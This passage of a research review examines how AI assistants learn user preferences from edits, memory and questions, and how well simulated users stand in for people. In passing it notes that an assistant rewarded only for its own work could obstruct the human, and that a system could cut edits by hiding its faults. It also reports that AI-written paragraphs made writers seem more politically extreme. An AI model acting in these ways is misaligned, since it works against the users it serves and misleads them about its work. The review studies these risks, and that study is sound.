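The best versions of CIPHER cut the edit cost by 32% for summaries and 73% for emails, but these are different versions, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. With MPNET in both tasks, the reduction for emails is 68%. Some of the edit cost was unavoidable, because even the system given the true preference needed some edits. CIPHER's best versions removed 37% of the avoidable edit cost for summaries and 78% for emails.

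In summarisation, the two methods that learned a single preference for every kind of text did 35% and 20% worse than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that these methods made the model specialise, which leads to more rewriting when it specialises in the wrong style. A film review wrongly retold for small children, for example, needs more rewriting than one in plain prose. The ecologist would have the same trouble if a system learned from her press summary that she likes short, lively sentences and then applied this to her methods section.

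### Fewer edits without the right preference

The researchers also checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other kinds of text. The best version of CIPHER passed this test 57% of the time for summaries (chance was 20%) and 49% for emails (chance was 25%). The version that needed the fewest edits to its emails passed only 36% of the time, the lowest of the four versions. A system can therefore save the user work without identifying what she wants.

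Only 25–27% of the earlier emails that CIPHER retrieved were of the same kind as the new one, about what random selection would give, so matching each email with similar ones cannot explain most of the 73% reduction. The storage rule in step five may explain part of it. Descriptions that led to few edits stay in the memory, so a description that suits several kinds of email can spread.

Most errors in summarisation came from the step that explains an edit. The model often missed that the user wanted short texts or short sentences, and it had trouble recognising a story told in the second person. Merging stored descriptions also lost detail. When some mentioned a second-person narrative and others just a narrative, the merged version often left out the second person.

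Learning could also be slow. A description from round 12 included only the user's preference for film reviews summarised in a clear, factual style. The question-and-answer format appears in a sample from round 123, after the system had summarised about 25 reviews. Newer models may need fewer examples, but the ecologist has only ten rounds for her whole proposal.

### People who were told what to prefer

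Gao and colleagues ran two small checks with people, both on summaries. Seven evaluators from the researchers' personal network compared 15 pairs of texts, each with an instruction about which style to prefer. In 73% of the pairs, the majority favoured CIPHER over the method that copies past edits. The paper reports that CIPHER had a win rate of 23.7% against the system that knew the preference, although the closest rates possible with 15 majority votes are 20% and 26.7%.

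In the second check, three people edited 20 summaries to fit an assigned style, leaving alone any that already did. On average, they made 211 changes to CIPHER's summaries and 98 to the informed system's. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of the informed system's unedited.

Assuming each method supplied ten of the texts, these people changed about 21 tokens per CIPHER summary, whereas the simulated user changed 165. The gap between the methods was also smaller with people. CIPHER's summaries needed about twice as many changes as the informed system's, compared with five times as many when GPT-4 edited. One likely reason is that a person can fix a sentence or two, whereas GPT-4 tended to rewrite the whole text once it had classified the style as wrong. The ratio is uncertain with only three editors, but the simulated totals probably overstate how much typing a person would save.

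Everyone in these checks worked from a written description of a style, so the checks measured how well the summaries fit that description, not whether CIPHER could discover what any of them actually liked. The same limit applies to the experiments by Misra and colleagues on these tasks.

### Remembering how a user likes to work

Some preferences concern how a system behaves while it helps. The ecologist might want it to outline its plan before writing, or to stop adding suggestions she didn't ask for. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system can learn such preferences over many separate conversations. It used 20 preferences based on research in psychology and human–computer interaction. Some were opposites, such as wanting friendly or blunt answers, or wanting a solution one step at a time or all at once. Others included wanting examples, several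 options with their trade-offs, or answers of no more than three sentences.

Each of 100 simulated users had three of these preferences, chosen at random, and a persona. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, simulated all the users. In each session of up to ten exchanges, the user brought a problem that the system could not see, answered the system's questions and kept a private draft of the solution. Each user had 20 sessions on each of five problem sets, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Unlike a grant proposal, these problems have a known right answer.

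The simulated user ignores any answer that breaks one of its preferences, even if the answer is correct, and this rule affects all the results. If a system explains a proof perfectly in four sentences to a user who wants three, the user leaves the draft unchanged and asks for a shorter version. Mehri and colleagues chose this rule to isolate the effect of following preferences, and they acknowledge that real people can learn from an answer in the wrong format.

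The next table gives averages over the five sets of problems when Llama 3.3 70B was also the assistant.

| Condition | Problems solved | Reminders from the user per session |
|---|---|---|
| The system sees the problem and works alone | 66.7% | – |
| It helps a user who has no preferences | 62.3% | – |
| It helps a user who has three preferences | 41.8% | 3.0 |
| The same, with a memory of earlier sessions | 46.4% | 2.0 |
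| The same, but told the preferences at the start | 46.3% | 1.6 |

Adding preferences lowered success by about 20 points, and memory recovered between four and five of those points. This gain is real within the test, but it partly measures obedience, because only answers that follow the preferences count as successes. It is therefore weak evidence that remembering preferences leads to better solutions for people. In the last row, even a system given the list of preferences needed 1.6 reminders per session, so learning what a user wants is only part of the problem.

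The memory is a set of notes on what the user wants, when each preference applies and how to satisfy it. The system updates the notes after each session by reviewing the conversation. It reads them at the start of the next session, and before each reply it uses another prompt to pick out the relevant ones. The notes averaged 216 tokens, about a hundredth of the length of the 20 conversations. They raised the system's success on medical questions from 46% to 50%, while giving it all its past conversations instead lowered success to 44%. Mem0, a general-purpose memory program, raised overall success to only 43.3%. It tended to store facts from earlier answers, which were little help with a new problem.

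Small models wrote poor notes, so the researchers trained two of them. They collected the messages in which the user insisted on a preference, and another model scored the notes on how completely and accurately they covered those messages. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, generates several sets of notes for one conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Qwen 2.5 7B had a success rate of 36.2% without memory, 35.2% with memory but no training, and 39.6% with memory after training.

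This training signal depends on users stating their complaints in words. If the ecologist changes a heading without comment, there is no message for the notes to cover. Mehri and colleagues say their simulated users lack, among other things, implicit preferences and preferences that change over time. They also left out coding problems because the simulated user did not reliably follow its instructions on them.

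Nineteen people from a university, with backgrounds in computing and electrical engineering, then tried the system for about an hour and a half each. They worked through three consecutive sessions under four conditions: coding tasks with and without memory, and a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding tasks with and without memory. The researchers again assigned preferences, such as seeing pseudocode before the program, and told participants to enforce them, but participants could also add their own.

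By the third session, coding conversations took 6.3 turns with memory and 10.1 without it, while mixed-task conversations took 4.7 turns with memory and 7.1 without it. Participants also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Tasks and system | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 3.42 | 3.89 |
| Coding, without memory | 3.79 | 2.63 |
| Mixed, with memory | 3.63 | 4.26 |
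| Mixed, without memory | 3.37 | 2.53 |

Satisfaction with the system without memory fell more than satisfaction with the system with memory rose. Much of the final difference may therefore be annoyance at having to repeat the same instructions, which the study required participants to do. The study supports the claim that memory spares people repetition, but it doesn't show whether memory improves their work, because nobody scored the finished programs, proofs or texts. Some participants also found the system with memory less personal when the type of task changed, and said that restating a preference worked better than relying on the notes.

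### Users whose goals form during the work

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who have yet to discover some of what they want. Unlike users who start with a full list of preferences, they often cannot answer a good question. The paper represents each user's goal as a set of trees, each branching from a vague wish into more specific ones. One of the ecologist's trees might run from "has practical value" to "is useful to farmers" to "tells farmers when to cut hedges".

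At the start, the user knows only a few of the vague wishes. If I_t is the set of wishes she has discovered by turn t, then

I_(t+1) = I_t ∪ {wishes one step below I_t that the reply shows or asks about}

She can state only the wishes in I_t. If the system asks, "What practical value should the project have?", she cannot answer. If it drafts a paragraph for farmers, or asks whether farmers could use the results, she recognises the wish and can request it from then on.

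Near misses also count towards discovering a wish. Each wish has a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong option adds 0.25 towards it. Suppose the ecologist's wish for a paragraph for farmers has a threshold of 0.6. The system offers one paragraph for town planners and one for beekeepers, which brings the total to 0.5. It then offers one for schools, which brings the total to 0.75, and the wish becomes "emerging". The ecologist can now hint that she wants someone who works closer to the fields. The threshold then resets, and crossing it again makes the wish fully discovered.

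This changes which behaviour a test rewards. CIPHER has to interpret edits that already express a user's preference, while the system in *DiscoverLLM* has to propose things that the user might recognise. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to help users discover what they wanted in a drawing task, its discovery score fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer. They give the same explanation for the low scores of CollabLLM, which other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions. But the simulator's rules prevent its users from answering open questions, so these results cannot confirm that real people have the same difficulty.

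Kim and colleagues trained two small models with a reward of one point for each newly discovered wish and a penalty of up to one point for long replies. They then measured the share of wishes each model uncovered in five turns, excluding those that every model or no model found. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3 8B uncovered 45.2%, compared with 39.0% for the same model with only a suitable prompt. In technical writing, which is closest to a grant proposal, training raised Qwen's score from 41.3% to 48.2% but left Llama's almost unchanged, from 49.1% to 49.0%. The researchers suggest that the trained models varied features that every article of this kind needs. Another model judged that the finished pieces met only about a third of the most specific wishes.

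To build each tree, a language model lists the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing meets, then makes them more and more general. Crowdworkers checked a sample of the links between requirements. They agreed that both requirements concerned the same aspect in 86% of cases, and that the lower one was more specific in 85% of those, so about 73% of the sampled links passed both checks.

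The whole goal therefore exists before the conversation starts, and only the user's awareness of it grows. Kim and colleagues say that they model discovery, not construction, so a system can bring up only what the user is already disposed to want. In the terms of the assistance game, θ is still fixed, but now the person does not know it either. A simulated ecologist could discover that she wants advice for farmers only if that wish was already in her tree. She could never get used to stock phrases, because nothing the system does can add or remove a wish.

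In a study without assigned preferences, 75 crowdworkers each picked a topic for a story, poem or personal essay and wrote it with one of three systems. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, these are 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model received one more high rating than the original. Participants who used the trained model also rated their texts higher and took no longer, though they were judging their own work. These results modestly support the researchers' claim that the simulated gains carry over to real users.

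The researchers also searched these conversations for changes of mind, which their simulator rules out, and found a genuine reversal in only 4 of the 75. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, while a proposal takes much longer and depends on outside news, such as a remark by an officer at the foundation.

Other simulators let users give up on a goal. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses problems that have a checkable answer. The original problem becomes the user's final request, and the user makes different requests in the turns leading up to it. The existing answer checker can then score the last reply, but the user always ends at a goal that the researchers fixed in advance. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds its users from recorded coding sessions. An intent can stay blocked until a condition is met, such as finishing an earlier step. The user can later drop it if circumstances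 change, or abandon it if the agent makes no progress. This is closer to how the ecologist might work, since she would stop asking for a third field season once she saw the budget.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

A simulated user can start from a realistic goal and still behave unlike a person. The role-play prompt in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a summary of what someone wanted in a real chatbot conversation, but a language model has to invent every message that follows. According to *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), such messages can sound natural but take the conversation in the wrong direction. For example, the simulated user may change the subject just after the assistant asks for a missing detail.

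The most direct comparison comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing test in which an agent changes flights or handles returns. In place of the simulated customer they put 451 people, who dealt with the same agent, and they compared these people with 31 simulators. For each behaviour, the similarity score is

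100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H the human one. For instance, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The overall index combines four groups of behaviours with agreement on ratings and on how often the agent succeeds. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

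The simulators were too easy to work with. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote but only 1% of GPT-4o's output. Simulated customers gave more details at once and tried another approach where a person might have complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. With four models trained specifically to imitate people, it succeeded less often than with people, which the researchers attributed to the models' difficulty in following the role.

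Simulated ratings were unreliable too. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings for seeming human and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. τ-bench's automatic check was no more reliable. People judged that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as passes had failed or only partly succeeded.

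More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. The researchers tried to improve GPT-5 mini's performance by rewriting its prompt to reflect their findings. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favorable to simulators, concluding that they can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants if they work from detailed user profiles. The two conclusions are compatible if a simulator can rank assistants correctly while misjudging how good each one is. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. They warn that their figures may not apply to other kinds of work. Their participants also role-played customers from written instructions, so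 the study tests how people pursue a goal that someone else has given them.

The errors in simulated results go in different directions, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. The customers in τ-bench were too lenient. The users in *MultiSessionCollab* were probably too strict, since they threw away correct answers, and CIPHER's user rewrote far more than people did. The sizes of the gains are therefore the least trustworthy part of these studies.

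Results that depend less on how the user communicates are safer to rely on. Applying a single preference to every kind of text can do harm when a person's wishes differ sharply between tasks, however she expresses them. A model that breaks a simulated user's explicit instructions will probably break some of the ecologist's too.

The tests of CIPHER and *MultiSessionCollab* cover only wrong inference, one of the four ways a learned goal can depart from the user's. Their simulated users have fixed preferences, so what the system learns cannot become outdated and the system cannot influence what they want. These users also compare every response with their preferences before reacting, so they rarely overlook a fault. Researchers could instead let the user see only a quarter of the faults in a draft, as in the earlier example, and still score the finished text against the full preference, which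 they know because they wrote it. A method that reduced the user's edits by making its faults harder to notice would then get a worse score.

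## Experiments on whether adaptation helps people finish better work

An ideal test of adaptation would give many ecologists the same system for writing proposals, with its learning switched on for half of them. Expert reviewers would score the finished proposals without knowing which ones were written with learning on, and each ecologist would say how well her proposal described the project she wanted. Several experiments have used parts of this design. Mehri and colleagues, for example, switched a system's memory on and off, but they assigned preferences to the participants, and nobody scored the finished work.

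### How well people and AI do together

Adaptation is meant to improve joint human-AI work, so it helps to know how such work usually turns out. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, includes many more results.

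| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Each figure is the gap between two averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means the average result with AI is better than about 70% of results people achieve alone.

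The second comparison is a harder test. Suppose reviewers would give 60 points to a proposal the ecologist wrote alone, 80 to one the system wrote alone and 72 to one they wrote together. The system's help would add 12 points to her score, but the joint proposal would still score 8 points below the system's own. The update has 171 results for this comparison and 1,955 for the first. The 95% confidence interval for the second comparison runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the 2024 figure, so the apparent decline may be due to chance.

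These averages are a rough guide to any particular task, because over 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences in the effect. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that human-AI combinations in the 2024 analysis often fell short in decision-making but showed promise in creative work. A second MIT Sloan account adds that they did better where people outperform the AI. A grant proposal is partly creative, which is encouraging, but models have improved a great deal since 2023 and may now write better proposals than many people.

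The analyses also cover human–AI systems of every kind, so we can't tell from them what adaptation adds. Comparing joint work with what the better party produces alone makes most sense when both parties know the goal. If the system doesn't know it, its 80-point proposal might be for the wrong study.

### Building a house from a plan only one player can see

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a Minecraft game in which only the human sees the plan, so the assistant cannot do the work alone. The players build on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. They can move, place a block or break one. The game has no chat, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the human does.

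The shared reward for each step is the reduction in distance to the goal:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here d is the smallest number of blocks the players must place or break to finish the house θ, s is the structure before the step, and s′ is the structure after it. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes.) If the assistant thinks a block is correct with probability p, it can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points for placing it. It should therefore place the block straight away only if p is above 50%, leaving aside what it might learn from the human's response.

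This helps explain why standard reinforcement learning failed. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which tries actions and makes the more rewarding ones more likely. PPO could build a house when it was given the plan, but when it had to guess, most of its early blocks were wrong. An assistant whose blocks are right 10% of the time loses 0.8 points per block on average, so it learns to do almost nothing and never becomes good at guessing. The reward was also noisy because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

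The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding an incentive to place correct ones, but the best version still built only 7% of the house. They warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work has a reason to stop the human from working.

### Planning with a predicted goal and a predicted partner

AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do about it. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it can work out exactly what each move does. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or whether a block is correct, so its neural network has to predict both. The network looks at everything the players have done so far and produces four outputs:

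- a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next
- a probability for each action the assistant should consider
- an estimate of the total reward still to come

The assistant then simulates many short continuations of the game:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried.
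2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the expected reward by averaging over the houses it considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, estimates the reward still to come, and updates the scores of the actions that led there.

In the game, the assistant prefers the actions it tried most often in the search. Training teaches the network to choose those actions directly, and a better network makes the next search better. Switching off the search after training made no difference to the results, but a version without a memory of earlier steps contributed nothing to the house, because the evidence about the plan is spread over the whole game.

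### Choosing a realistic partner for practice

The assistant needs a simulated human to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them with an experienced player's help. Some simulated humans learned to imitate these recordings, and others learned only to maximize reward. A third group combined the two by searching for good actions among those a person would likely take. The table compares the best of each kind with people building alone. A lower prediction error means the simulated human better predicted what people did next.

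| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only builder was far more efficient than people. The imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up and it built much more slowly than people. The combined version came close on both measures. Assistants that practised with the combined builders also did best with other simulated builders, and those that practised with reward-only builders did worst. The same concern applies to simulated customers and writers, because a system can learn to rely on a partner who behaves better than real users do.

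The next table shows how the assistants performed with simulated builders on houses not seen in training. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on example answers.

| Simulated builder | Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
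| Imitation only | Best PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Trained to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With the more realistic builder, AssistanceZero cut human actions from 245 to 179, or by 27%, and slightly more of the house was finished.

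### Sixteen people and an assigned house

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant built one assigned house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. The order of the conditions varied between participants, which matters because people get faster at rebuilding the same house. Nobody told participants which assistant they were working with.

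Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others. A writing assistant should similarly carry the ecologist's change to forty hedgerows through to the budget.

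This is good evidence that inferring a hidden goal can save people effort. The experiment could not show better work, because everyone was building towards a fixed plan that was not their own. Both assistants could respond to what the human had built, so the comparison with the imitation-trained assistant tests a whole training method. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which would have required judging single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Their argument that assistance games could replace RLHF still needs a direct test.

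### Rewarding a reply for what happens later

To apply the method to language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a task and another judge whether the conversation achieves it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a writing and coding assistant in a similar way. For each possible reply, their method simulates the next few turns several times, scores the resulting conversations and averages the scores. The score for a conversation is

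success at the task + engagement − min(λ × tokens, 1)

A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. At a penalty of 0.0001 points per token, for example, a 2,000-token conversation loses 0.2 points.

Suppose the system can either draft the ecologist's methods section now or first ask when sampling can start. A draft looks more helpful, so scoring only the next reply would favor it. But if the draft assumes sampling in February, she has to explain the flood and wait for a new version. Drafting first might lead to a success score of 0.6 and a length penalty of 0.3, while asking first might lead to a success score of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1. Leaving engagement aside, the totals are 0.3 for drafting first and 0.7 for asking first.

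Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user. Their main baseline was the same model with a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions. According to the abstract, training improved task performance by 18.5%, which is the average of the relative gains in three tasks. The gain for documents was only 5%, as the score for overlap with a target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8. On coding problems, the pass rate rose from 11% to 13%. The engagement score for documents rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but engagement was also part of the training reward.

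### Writers working from a list of topics

In the study with people, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with help from the trained model, the original or the prompted one. They chose a topic from a list and could decide how to develop it, so the goal was partly their own. They made notes on what they wanted to say, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant.

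Participants rated documents written with the trained model 8.5 out of 10 on average. Around 57% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. The shares who rated their document "good" or better were much closer, at 91% and 89%. Participants who used the trained model also took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model and 15.6% less than those who used the prompted one. Satisfaction rose by 17.6%.

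The quality ratings came from the people who had just written the documents, so they may partly reflect a more enjoyable conversation. The study doesn't show whether an independent reader would have preferred the resulting text. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", which suggests that questions can help people form a goal as well as state one.

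The instructions may also have favoured an assistant that asks questions. Wu and colleagues told participants to share their notes gradually, as people usually do with a chatbot. An assistant could therefore appear insightful by asking for something the participant had already written down. If the ecologist pasted in her notes on the budget cap and the flooded field at the start, she would need those questions less. The experiment supports training models for longer conversations, but it did not test learning from edits or memory between tasks.

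### Asking about preferences before the work

In the next experiment, the preferences were the participants' own, but they did not build anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned each participant for up to five minutes and then had to predict the participant's answers to a set of new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered three domains:

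- Content recommendation: which of 16 online articles they would like to read.
- Moral reasoning: in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- Email validation: which of 54 strings of characters looked like valid email addresses.

GATE could ask open-ended questions, ask yes-or-no questions or make up examples for people to judge. In each domain, another group spent up to five minutes writing down their preferences instead. For articles, two further groups labelled real examples. The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. For example, if GPT-4 gave an 80% probability that someone would want to read an article, the score was 0.8 when they did and 0.2 when they did not. The main measure was higher for methods that raised this score quickly.

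Open-ended questions did significantly better than the other approaches for articles, but only matched written descriptions for moral reasoning. For email addresses, they did significantly better than written descriptions, but they did not significantly improve on having no information. Written descriptions made the email predictions slightly worse than having none. When the researchers used a newer model, GPT-4o, to make predictions from the same conversations, open-ended questions kept their lead for articles but not for emails.

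The failed descriptions show why asking people to write down their standards may not be enough. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who described their taste in articles rated their descriptions 5.3 out of 7 for coverage at first, but 3.9 after seeing the actual articles. The ecologist might likewise say she wants short sentences, then approve a long one because it makes the sampling design clear.

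Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed what people wanted. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had answered questions from GPT-4 or written a description. This is some evidence that the questions did not influence preferences, but changes in opposite directions could have canceled out. The conversations were also short, and the study did not reward GPT-4 for steering anyone's preferences.

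The study measures how well a model can predict someone's answers, which is only part of helping them write. A system could predict exactly which openings the ecologist would reject and still be unable to write one she likes. Early questions also could not have revealed the advice for farmers.

### Learning from edits to plans and emails

In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that keeps learning during the work. It helps an organiser invite speakers to a seminar series. The system proposes a plan and drafts the emails, and when the organiser changes either, it turns the changes into written rules and email templates. For instance, if the organiser corrects the date format in one email, the next draft uses the new format. If a speaker asks to appear by video and no rule covers this, the system pauses, asks the organiser and saves the answer as a new rule.

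Ten people from a university community used the system for an hour on each of two consecutive days. The researchers gave them the task of scheduling four simulated speakers for four dates, but participants could choose the tone of the emails and how often to send reminders. The table shows average ratings out of 7, some of them approximate.

| Rating | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with the system drafting emails | 5.7 | 6.8 |
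| Comfort with it drafting and sending them | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Reliance on the system | 4.90 | 5.75 |
| Match with the participant's values | 5.50 | 6.12 |
| Effort | 3.20 | 1.88 |

The rise in reliance was statistically significant, while the fall in effort narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054). One participant noticed that the system had picked up their style and that they were editing less. But everyone used the adapting version on both days, so practice could account for some of the improvement. A second group whose edits the system discarded overnight would have separated the effect of practice from that of adaptation. Greater reliance also helps people only when the system has learned the right rules, and it makes errors harder to catch when the rules are wrong.

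Long and colleagues also followed two organisers through three real events, lasting 4, 7 and 12 days, in which 27 speakers received invitations. The goals and consequences were real, and the organisers approved every action. Both found the system useful, and one said it saved a lot of time. But before each event they spent more than two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers and refining the rules, a step one of them called essential. For an event with ten invitations, that is more than 12 minutes of preparation per speaker, so the time saved may depend on whether the rules can be reused. Because the deployments had no comparison group, they are better evidence that the system can work in practice than of how much it helps.

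Saving an answer as a rule can also lead the system to apply it too broadly. An organiser who lets a famous professor appear by video may still want a student from the next building to attend in person. If the system saves the permission as "Zoom is allowed", it will let both appear by video. Asking whether the answer covers everyone would avoid the mistake, but the organiser would have to answer another question.

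### The cost of answering questions

The rule for when to ask compares the burden of a question with the expected harm from a wrong guess. The study by Wu and colleagues shows that questions can take more time than they save. If a document takes 100 minutes with the original model, the reported differences imply about 90 minutes with the trained model and 106 with the model prompted to ask questions. One user of the prompted model complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". Some users of the trained model also had to repeat themselves, but that model still saved time overall.

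However, the trained model asked too many questions in a separate test. Wu and colleagues had models answer questions about short stories, some of which had more than one possible meaning. They tested a version of the model that had learned to ask for clarification during coding tasks.

| Model | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
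| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 53% | 28% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If 20 out of 100 are, the trained model asks about 22 more questions than the untrained one, but only 7 of them concern ambiguous requests. If each of those 7 questions prevents one mistake, the extra questions are worthwhile only if correcting a mistake takes at least three times as much effort as answering a question. If half of the guesses would have been right anyway, correcting a mistake must take at least six times as much effort. The ecologist would be better off with the trained model when planning field seasons, where a mistake takes 40 times as much effort as a question, but with the untrained model when wording a sentence, where it takes only twice as much.

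GATE's participants generally found answering yes-or-no questions and responding to examples less demanding than writing a description, while open-ended questions tended to reveal more. The benefit levelled off within the five minutes, so a longer interview might have added effort without much new information. Poorly chosen questions also waste time. Mixtral, an open model that Li and colleagues also tested, spent more than ten turns on post-apocalyptic fiction after one participant mentioned liking it, until the participant asked to talk about running instead.

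A question can also interrupt someone who is concentrating. If the ecologist is halfway through rewriting the summary, answering a question about equipment may take ten seconds, but regaining her focus may take several minutes. Measures of total time and effort include this disruption but don't separate it from the work of answering. A system could reduce the disruption by saving minor questions until she finishes a section and interrupting only when its next step depends on the answer.

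Participants in the *DoubleAgents* study valued being interrupted when a speaker's message raised something the system's rules did not cover. One participant called this one of its most important features because it showed that the system would not "execute something random". In a test of 100 messages, the system correctly identified whether its rules covered the message 93% of the time. Participants felt able to check routine emails less closely because they knew the system would pause in uncertain cases. They were still reluctant to let it ask speakers for clarification without approval, because they wanted to decide for themselves what to ask and how.

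## Experiments on whether people's corrections preserve what they meant

Participants in the *DoubleAgents* study read routine emails less closely once they trusted the system to pause when it was unsure, so leaving an email unchanged was weak evidence that they agreed with every line. Methods that learn from edits often treat unchanged text as strong evidence of agreement. CIPHER, for example, keeps its current description of the user's preferences whenever the user changes very little. To test whether people want what they leave alone, a researcher needs a record of what they meant that is independent of their edits.

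### An opinion in one's own words and in an AI version

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, obtained such a record by having people write everything themselves first. In the summer of 2025, 1,501 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race each gave an opinion on three political proposals from a list of 100. For each proposal:

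1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. They listed at least two reasons.
3. They wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph.
5. The writer edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion.
6. They chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their opinion to someone.

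Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were small. The median similarity between the text before and after editing was 0.96, where 1 means identical. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience is an unlikely explanation, because they had already written their own version.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own text, since nobody would normally send a version they liked less. The table shows how the AI versions, including any edits, changed readers' impressions, and how far writers agreed that they would be okay with AI having that effect.

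| Impression | Change with AI (100-point scale) | Writers' acceptance of the change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.3 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.3 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident (+7.4) and more optimistic (+9.5), but less angry (−3.2). The odds that readers placed them in a higher education bracket were about five times as high. These differences appeared whether or not the researchers included the writers' edits, so the edits did little to remove them.

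A shift of 4.3 points is modest for any one writer but matters more across many, because the errors do not cancel out. All three models changed readers' impressions by similar amounts, and no two produced significant effects in opposite directions. AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike. Ratings of their confidence, for instance, had a standard deviation of 20.5 points, compared with 24.1 for people's own paragraphs.

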